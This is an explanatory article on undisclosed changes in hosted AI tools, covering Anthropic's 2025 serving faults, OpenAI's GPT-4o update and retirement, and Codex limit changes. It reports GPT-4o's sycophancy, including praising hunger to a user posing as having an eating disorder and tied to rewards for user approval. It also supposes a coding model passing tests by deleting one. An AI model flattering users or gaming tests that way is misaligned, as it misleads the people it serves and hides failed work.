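# Silent changes in hosted AI tools, and what pinned versions, open weights and inspectable software can do about them

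## What can change inside a hosted AI service

A hosted AI service runs an AI model on the provider's computers and sends the answers to users over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Both companies also sell coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine while the model runs on the company's servers. Each product uses a large language model, a program that continues text one small piece at a time. The model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training. Much other software runs between the weights and the user, and the provider can change most of it at any time without renaming the product.

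A change is silent if it affects a tool's behaviour and the provider does not announce it to users before or when it takes effect, even if the provider explains it weeks later. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use a stricter definition, under which a change is silent unless the disclosure ties it to a named version and a date. They also point out that current governance rules mostly concern the model's weights, whereas many changes happen in the software around them.

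That software is easiest to understand by following one request through it. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, presumably for handling an application's logins, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code works.

### The harness

The developer types the six words into Claude Code, which is a harness, the program around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and loops until the task is done. Before anything leaves the machine, the harness combines the request with a system prompt (the product builder's instructions, placed before the user's text), definitions of the tools the model may use, and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it also adds other material, including the project's standing instructions, notes about files that have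 changed on disk, and the lines that credit Claude in a saved change.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same step for Codex, whose source code is public. Codex prepares instructions specific to the chosen model, a list of tools, a description of the folders the model may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder, followed by the user's sentence. OpenAI's server then arranges these pieces into the final prompt and adds its own system message, which the program on the user's machine does not control.

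For auth.ts, the model first outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the result, three failures. On the second pass, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it outputs a message that the job is finished. Each pass sends the conversation so far to the provider in a new request, so longer jobs are more likely to hit a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, a job of four passes has about a 4% chance of hitting it, and a job of fifty passes about 39%.

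The provider writes the harness, but it runs on the user's machine, and the user can see a fair amount of what it does. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's disk. According to Anthropic's setup guide, it also updates itself in the background by default, and the new version takes effect the next time it starts. Its instructions can therefore change from one session to the next unless the user has turned updates off.

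To a user, a change in the harness can look just like a change in the model. When a conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary, which may omit an early instruction such as "do not edit the tests". If a new version of the harness compacted sooner, the model would seem to have become worse at keeping track of earlier messages. In Claude Code, the saved files might help the developer trace the cause. In Codex, some of the evidence is unavailable because OpenAI's server now does the compacting and returns an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

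### From a model name to a version

The harness also has to specify a model. It can send a model ID, which identifies one fixed version, or start from an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias `opus` currently leads to Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and to the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a Microsoft platform that also offers Claude. So two developers with identical settings can send the auth.ts request to different models.

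The model behind an alias can change often. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, `deepseek-chat` from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Chatbot users get even less information. Of the seven providers in their sample with both a chatbot and an interface for programmers, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

Version pinning means staying on one fixed version of a model or program until one decides to change it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common flaws in software that calls language models, treats the lack of pinning as a defect in the calling program. Its example is a program that requests `gpt-4o` instead of `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The remedy is to use the dated name and record it with the results. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but pinning the model does not fix the other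 parts of the service.

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, is set separately from the model and has its own default. Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Opus 5.5 to "medium". A subscriber on Anthropic's Max plan who had never changed the model or the effort level would have moved from Opus 5 at high effort to Opus 5.5 at medium effort when Claude Code reached version 2.1.280. Anthropic documents the switch and reports that, in its own tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort. It also reports that higher effort on Opus 5.5 led to more checking of edge cases. For auth.ts, higher effort could produce a repair that passes the three failing tests and also handles a login nobody had written a test for.

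### Classifiers and routing

Providers run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories for the company's recent models, including cyberattacks, biological harm and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and says that harmless work can trigger most of them. Depending on the category, the service either refuses a flagged request or uses a fallback, sending the request to a different, usually less capable, model than the one the user chose.

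The first message of a session carries the project's standing instructions and a summary of recent file changes along with the developer's request. Anthropic warns that if the repository contains security material, this context alone can trigger the classifier, even when the request looks harmless, as the auth.ts one does. A session on Opus 5.5 would then move to Opus 4.8 and stay there until the developer switched back. When the switch happens in the main conversation, Claude Code shows a notice, and users can have it pause before switching.

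When a program calls the model directly, each response includes the name of the model that answered. The program can ask Anthropic to choose the fallback model, but Anthropic can then change its choice without any change to the program, and it does not publish the routing for each model. After one fallback, the service may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those turns lack the marker that shows a handoff, so the program has to check the model name in every response.

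The provider alone controls the classifiers and the routing rules. Users see the results, which might be more refusals than last week or a weaker answer labelled with an older model's name. Routing also determines which of the provider's machines handle a request. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample whose responses disclosed this route.

### The serving stack

The request now reaches the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and choose the output. (Strictly, the request router is also part of this stack.) Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text that each have a number. It then uses the weights to calculate a score for every token that could come next, and a sampler picks one. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, often thousands of times for one answer.

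A common rule for sampling gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the sampler picks the leading token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The weights are identical in both cases. A single different token early on, say one that opens the test file before the code, can send the whole auth.ts job down another path.

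Quantization can alter the scores themselves. It stores weights at lower precision, using fewer bits, to save memory and cost at some risk to quality. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only Together AI disclosed the quantization setting for each model. Groq, another host, offered the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, without stating its precision.

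Users can see almost nothing of this layer. The model's reasoning might give a clue, but Codex receives it encrypted, with a readable summary, and interactive Claude Code sessions hide it by default. A change here may show up only as slightly different answers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that when a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an update to the serving infrastructure.

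### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose the auth.ts request produces a clean repair on Monday, but on Tuesday the model makes the tests pass by deleting one of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists four possible causes that an outsider cannot easily tell apart: new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system, or randomness in sampling. A change in the harness is a fifth possible cause.

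Their own small experiment shows the difficulty. They ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models through the web interface. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but that seems too strong, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another. With so few runs, chance explains the result about as well. Statistical tests on many more answers can show that something changed, though usually not what.

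A change can affect a model's capability, meaning what it can do, or only its behaviour, meaning what it does by default. If the clean repairs return when the developer raises the effort setting or adds "do not delete tests", only the behaviour had changed. If no prompt or setting brings them back, the service has lost a capability, at least for this developer, even if the cause is a fallback to another model and the original model is unchanged.

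Test scores often do not distinguish a change in a model's ability from a change in how it presents its answers. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The model may have become worse at programming, or it may have started to wrap good code in formatting or explanation that a computer cannot execute. The figure alone does not show which happened, but either change would break a program that ran the model's answers directly as code.

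### Why providers change things

Providers mostly change their services to repair faults, add features and improve their models, and users generally want them to. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* presents research by the think tank The Future Society on 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. Updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. Only 4.8% of the updates concentrated on safety and security. These figures are of little use for understanding silent changes, because changelogs record what providers chose to announce.

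Safety work also requires frequent changes. Anthropic is still revising the classifiers on its Fable models to block fewer harmless requests, which would help a developer whose auth.ts job fell back by mistake. Providers may also have reason to withhold some details of these changes, since a detailed account of a new filter may help people get around it.

Cost is another factor. Bolin notes that running the model generally costs far more than moving data over the network, so Codex's engineers focus on running the model more efficiently. Shorter reasoning also saves computation. Old versions are expensive to keep, and *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from the finance-industry software foundation FINOS, lists the strain of running several versions at once among the obstacles to good version control. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist strict disclosure rules because the rules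 would add compliance work, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility.

### What users might ask for

The users' case against silent changes runs in four steps:

1. People build work on a tool's behaviour. They tune prompts to it, write software that expects answers in a certain format, and in regulated industries may have to reproduce an old result for an auditor.
2. They cannot see most of what causes that behaviour.
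3. The provider can change those causes, and may gain by doing so even when some users lose.
4. So users need notice, a fixed version, a view inside, or a copy they can keep.

The third step establishes only that an incentive exists. A provider that quietly made its product worse would risk losing customers, and many harmful changes are probably mistakes or repairs with side effects. The fourth step does not follow for everyone. A person who uses a chatbot for occasional questions may be better off with whatever the provider considers its best current model. The argument is strongest for people whose work could break when the model changes, such as those with a tested product or a long-running project.

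A remedy can meet one of the four demands while failing another. Notice means that the provider tells users about a change before or when it happens. The developer with the auth.ts job could then rerun old tasks and look for problems, but could not refuse the change. Notice can also be minimal. Claude Code 2.1.257 replaced some users' saved choice of Fable 5, a fixed version, with the alias `fable`, and displayed "(auto-updated)" once at startup to mark the change.

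A pinned version lets users delay a change until they are ready for it. Pinning doesn't require the provider to explain the change, and it works only as long as the provider keeps that version running. It also covers only the layer that is pinned, so a tool can still change if its developer pins the model but lets the harness update itself.

Inspection means being able to read the program's source, its prompts and its exchanges with the model. It would let the developer discover that an instruction disappeared during compaction. Inspection doesn't prevent changes, and it may cover only the software that runs on the user's machine. Anyone can read the source of Codex, for example, but not the weights or the serving stack on OpenAI's servers.

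A user's own copy of the weights or the harness keeps working after the provider withdraws the product, but the user then has to find hardware for it and do without the provider's later repairs. Even with the weights on disk, the developer would not know why the model deleted a test, because the weights are billions of numbers.

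## Claude in August and September 2025: same weights, worse answers

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, but by late August they had become more frequent and persistent, so the company opened an investigation. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, attributed the complaints solely to three overlapping faults in the company's serving stack, so on its account the weights never changed.

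Anthropic sells Claude through its own API (the interface that lets other programs call the model) and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimized software. The faults therefore reached different customers at different times.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Cloud platforms |
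|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Bedrock: at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Google Cloud: under 0.0004% |
| Unlikely tokens given high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus models); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Unaffected |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Unaffected |

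### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token window and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August its router began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers, about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent many more there. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

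Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. One commenter in the Hacker News forum thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) guessed that the servers used some memory-saving shortcut meant for very long prompts.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. In a job like the auth.ts repair, where every pass is a new request, one bad assignment at the start could affect the whole job, while a colleague with identical settings might have noticed nothing.

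About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. That is compatible with a fault that began at 0.8%, because at that rate about 45 independent requests give a 30% chance of at least one bad one. (The true calculation is messier, because stickiness bunched the bad requests together and the share rose at the end of August.)

Users in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about what the 30% meant. One thought a single degraded message was "basically nothing" and wished Anthropic had published the full distribution. Another suspected that the figure included inactive subscribers, which would make the share among active users higher. The postmortem doesn't settle either point. Someone who used Claude Code through Google Cloud reported no decline, which fits the fact that fewer than one in 250,000 requests were affected there.

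### Unlikely tokens made likely

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers that ran its own API. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A few users who asked a question in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The sampling formula from the previous section shows how an error in one score can change the output. If the leading token has a score of 10, a Thai token has a score of 0 and the temperature is 1, the sampler would pick the Thai token about once in 22,000 tries. If an error raised the Thai token's score to 10, the sampler would pick it half the time. Anthropic did not publish which calculation went wrong, so these numbers only illustrate the kind of fault.

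Users first heard about this on 29 August. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, describes degraded answers from Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, caused by a rollout of the "inference stack" (the serving stack). The dates and models match the corruption fault. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and called the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Sonnet 4 had the same fault until 2 September, several days after Anthropic rolled back the change for Opus 4.1.

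### Dropping the most likely token

The last fault was in the step that decides which tokens the sampler may choose from. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. The software has to find those tokens in the model's vocabulary, which in a modern model can contain around 200,000 tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many.

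Exact selection was slow on this hardware. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, calculated for a typical search problem that a TPU could afford only about four simple operations per score before selection slowed the whole computation down. They designed an approximate method, which Google's programming library JAX provides and which appears to be the one Anthropic used. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Approx. Top-K*, describe its two stages:

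1. Divide the scores into buckets and keep only the highest score in each.
2. Sort these winners and return the top *k*.

The method makes a mistake when two of the true top *k* fall into the same bucket, because only the higher one survives. More buckets make this rarer. If *r* is the share of the true top *k* that should survive on average, the number of buckets needed is roughly

$$B \approx \frac{k-1}{1-r}$$

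The default target in JAX is 0.95. For the top 40 tokens, that means about 780 buckets, so the software sorts about 780 scores instead of 200,000. The most likely token should never be lost, since it always has the highest score in its bucket.

Suppose the model is writing code and has just produced `user.`, and only six tokens could come next. The software sorts them into three buckets and keeps the three most likely tokens. (Real use needs far more buckets, and top-p doesn't keep a fixed number of tokens, but this makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) The last three columns show each token's chance of being picked.

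| Token | Bucket | Model's probability | Exact top 3 | Approximate, working | Approximate, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | A | 60% | 67% | 72% | 0% |
| `name` | B | 20% | 22% | 24% | 61% |
| `email` | A | 10% | 11% | 0% | 30% |
| `role` | B | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| `token` | C | 3% | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| `age` | C | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the method works, it drops `email`, which shares a bucket with `id`, and keeps the less likely `token`. Its designers accepted this error, which seldom matters. In the faulty column, the weights are fine and the model still calculates 60% for `id`, three times the probability of the next candidate. But the software has dropped `id`, so the sampler cannot choose it.

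Anthropic had noticed a related problem in December 2024. At a temperature of zero, the sampler should always choose the most likely token, but Anthropic's TPU software sometimes dropped it. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to number formats. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) could convert some steps to 32 bits for speed. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, the 32-bit format can hold 1.00390625 but the 16-bit one cannot. Steps that round differently can rank two tokens with nearly equal probabilities in a different order, and the most likely token could be dropped as a result.

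On 26 August (25 August elsewhere in the postmortem), Anthropic deployed new sampling code to fix this mismatch. It also removed the December workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a separate compiler fault that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

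Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that fitted it. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too, as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which it found was no longer prohibitively slow. The switch slightly changed which tokens are included near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warned in a footnote to its postmortem that a few users might want to retune that setting. They cannot do so in the API version of October 2026, which rejects requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), though developers can stay on the older version.

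### Why it took weeks to find

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users first. Anthropic admits these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In the auth.ts job, a stray character might break the code on one pass, and the model might repair it on the next after the tests fail. A benchmark that scores only the final code would record a success, even though the user would have waited longer and used more of their subscription's allowance.

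Chance variation in the scores is another obstacle. If a model solves 70% of the tasks in a 500-task benchmark, its score has a standard error of about two percentage points. A fault that completely ruined 0.8% of the tasks would lower the score by about half a point, too little to notice in a single run. And a benchmark that does not pass through the live router can't detect a routing fault.

The complaints were hard to interpret too. The faults had different symptoms and affected different models on different platforms, so they looked like random deterioration. Reports spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine. Its privacy rules, which protect customers, also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from the examples they needed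 to reproduce the faults.

Some critics thought ordinary software testing would have caught more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic checks of single pieces of code. The criticism seems fair for top-k, where a test can compare the approximate result with the exact one. But such a test could have missed a fault that appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

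### Accident or cost-cutting?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), an earlier Hacker News discussion, one commenter guessed that the company had cut corners with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Another was certain that the company had degraded Claude on purpose because it was running out of capacity or money. New weekly usage limits had taken effect on 28 August, during the trouble, and the company's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August, so a motive was at least plausible.

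On 9 September, Anthropic denied deliberately lowering quality in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It repeated the denial in the postmortem, writing that it never lowers quality because of high demand, time of day or server load.

The details mostly support the company, because deliberate degradation is a poor explanation of these three faults. Inserting Thai words into English answers saves nothing, and sending short requests to servers built for very long ones is an unlikely way to economize. Anthropic also gave the compiler's engineers code that reproduced the top-k fault, and fixed the fault in a way that made the service slightly less efficient.

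Still, two of the three incidents involved software meant to make the models run faster. In its status notice of 29 August, Anthropic had said that it "often" makes changes to improve efficiency, while intending to keep quality the same. So users who blamed efficiency measures were partly right about the cause, even if they were wrong about the intention. Explaining three accidents also doesn't prove the company's broader claim that it never lowers quality under load, and customers can't see the routing logs or server settings that might.

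A customer made this point on 9 September in the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), which asked for change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. The postmortem eight days later supplied much of this, including percentages for the routing fault. It gave no rate for the other two faults, and every figure came from Anthropic.

The complaints are weak evidence about what happened on the servers, because a real fault and a general suspicion can produce very similar posts. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts from before and after model releases. After the release of Claude 4.1, the share of posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points. Some of these users objected to Anthropic's denials more than to the faults. But one had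 advised saving screenshots as soon as the model came out, expecting the company to make it worse within weeks, and users were also angry about usage limits throughout the same discussions.

### Why a pinned model ID would not have helped

A program that requested Sonnet 4 by its model ID in August 2025 would have been as likely to get worse answers as any other. The ID fixes the weights, but by Anthropic's account the weights did not cause the problem. The model name in each response can reveal a switch to a fallback model, but here it would have been correct throughout.

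Pinning would have helped a little with diagnosis. A developer who trusts the promise that the weights behind an ID stay fixed can rule them out as the cause of worse answers, and Anthropic's documentation now points to the serving infrastructure first. Using Claude through Google Cloud would have avoided nearly all of the problems, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known that in August, and the next fault might affect Google Cloud instead.

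### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic said it had built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve customers. It added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and planned tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

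These measures should shorten the next incident of this kind. They don't give customers a way to check for themselves, since Anthropic did not promise to publish the test results. They also focus on the serving stack, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints that returned in spring 2026 came from changes in Claude Code and two related products, and the API was unaffected.

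## ChatGPT and Codex, 2025 to 2026: an update withdrawn, a model removed, a reasoning budget lowered

The Claude faults of August 2025 were accidental and, by Anthropic's account, did not change the weights. A few months earlier, OpenAI had deliberately changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Developers using OpenAI's API could pin a dated version, but ChatGPT users could not.

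### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test reported by Bloomberg and retold in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it produced lines celebrating hunger.

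The cause lay in training. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

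The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

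$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where *w* is the weight on signals that track what users like. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as *w* is below about 0.29. Two changes that each add 0.15 to *w* would both look harmless when tested separately, but with both in place the flattering answer wins, by 0.69 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights.)

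Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, with the safety tests mostly concerning malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of users tried it in a live trial. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

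The live trial was also a poor check on this problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just started to reward, so a model that had become better at winning approval would probably do well.

Some of the staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

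The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to curb the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. So in less than a week OpenAI served the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and then the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

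OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. That is believable, but it shows a weakness in letting the provider decide whether to announce a change, because OpenAI's best evidence that this one was minor came from the same tests that missed the flattery.

OpenAI promised to tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain known limitations. Near the end of the same post, however, it promised only to "try" to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It also said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch and might let volunteers test some updates first.

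Some users wanted more than notice. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one asked for a simple change log and the ability to defer or decline an update. Another asked when people would understand how the model differed from day to day, and added that "A twitter post is not sufficient." In its first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had instead offered a choice of several default personalities, on the grounds that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. That choice might help someone who dislikes flattery, but it doesn't let anyone keep an earlier version of the model.

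### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT, because it wanted to spare people from having to choose a model. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower one that reasons at length, and a router picked between them for each message. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Some early comparisons between GPT-5 and GPT-4o were therefore made while the router was broken.

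Users objected immediately. Some had routines that depended on how GPT-4o behaved and had no time to adapt them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recalls that others had become attached to the model. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. On 12 August he announced that GPT-4o was back for all paying users and said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before any future removal. Users on the free plan did not get it back.

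OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In April the company had learned that following users' immediate preferences could produce a worse model, and in August users were asking for the return of a model known for pleasing people. So OpenAI could reasonably doubt that their preference proved GPT-4o was better for them. Still, the April rollback had removed the most sycophantic version, and someone who wants a warm writing partner is not necessarily asking for praise.

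After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it needed to treat this use with great care. On 26 August 2025 the company was sued by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

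The routing started later that month. Users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some answers came from another model, and on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing the system. It routed each message separately and could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

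OpenAI's case for routing was that a person in crisis should get the model best able to respond, even if they had picked a different one weeks earlier for other reasons. Subscribers answered that they were paying for GPT-4o and losing it in the emotional conversations where many of them valued it most. Many also resented a system that overrode an adult's choice, especially when it misread an ordinary message.

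Whether this was a silent change depends on the definition. OpenAI had announced the plan more than three weeks earlier but had not given a start date. The change was silent under Abraham and Bucknall's stricter definition, which requires notice to include a named version and a date. Telling users only when they ask also leaves out those who don't suspect a change. A label on every rerouted message would inform them, but it might also tell a distressed person that software had flagged them, which could be a reason to omit it.

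On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the qualities users liked in the older model, that people could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that removing the model would let it focus on the models most people use.

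The 0.1% figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. Free users could not choose the model, so the share among people who could must have been higher. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% may also be a few hundred thousand people. But keeping a large model running for a small group takes hardware and staff time that could go to everyone else, and this group had already had six more months with it.

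OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of two models that OpenAI said it had shaped with feedback from GPT-4o users, and anyone who had rebuilt their routines around it had to do so again. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations now continue on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, until 3 April. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both remained available through the API.

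### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

The next dispute concerned Codex, though OpenAI had not withdrawn or renamed the model. It had recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the newsletter Latent Space (2026), Altman said that usage of Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work grew 2.5 times in one week, and warned that there might be trouble scaling up. In mid-July, users reported two reductions in what they were getting.

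One concerned reasoning effort in Codex. The internal budget, or "juice", behind the user-selectable "max" level had reportedly fallen from 960 to 128, while the level kept its name. Anthropic had angered users that spring by lowering Claude Code's default effort, but users could at least see that setting.

The reported drop is 87%. OpenAI has not explained what the number measures, and an easy task may never use the full budget, so the model did not necessarily do 87% less reasoning. The auth.ts repair might have come out the same, but harder jobs could have suffered more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports performance as a curve across levels of effort instead of as a single score. If the budget behind "max" changes, the user moves to another point on that curve without changing any settings.

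OpenAI also reduced Codex's context window from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens. Codex keeps 5% in reserve, so the usable part shrank from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens, a drop of about 27%. Codex therefore compacted long sessions into summaries sooner, and subscribers complained that the summaries lost details and earlier instructions.

Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, explained the changes in posts on X. According to Latent Space's summary, OpenAI had returned the context limit to 272,000 because the larger limit affected billing and usage in unintended ways. It had also reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort. More efficient serving now gave subscribers roughly 10% more usage, and OpenAI was fixing a problem with excessive use of multiple agents. By this account, the lower reasoning budget was part of a temporary experiment connected with usage that had since ended.

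The explanation for the context window change makes technical sense. Every pass resends the conversation, so a pass near the 372,000-token limit processes about 37% more text than one near the 272,000-token limit. Subscribers with long sessions would use up their allowance faster, and Sottiaux said this had happened more than OpenAI intended. He also described 272,000 as a return to the earlier limit, though it was a cut for people who had only known GPT-5.6 Sol at 372,000.

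On 13 July Sottiaux said that the higher limit would return within days, but subscribers were still asking for it in early August. That month Sottiaux, posting as Tibo, published instructions for giving GPT-5.6 Sol a window of one million tokens by editing two settings in a file on the user's machine. He added that OpenAI had tuned the default for performance and cost. In July, when the default was 372,000 tokens, he had also called it well tuned. Both statements could be true if cost had come to matter more since July, but users can learn little from them about which limit is best for the quality of their work.

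With the instructions, subscribers had a documented way to override the provider's default, which ChatGPT users never had with GPT-4o, but they had no such setting for the number behind "max".

Nobody ran a controlled test of either change. A proper test would have run the same tasks many times at budgets of 960 and 128, with everything else held fixed, and only OpenAI could set the budget. Complaints about worse code in July might have been due to the lower budget, earlier compaction, the problem with multiple agents, or chance.

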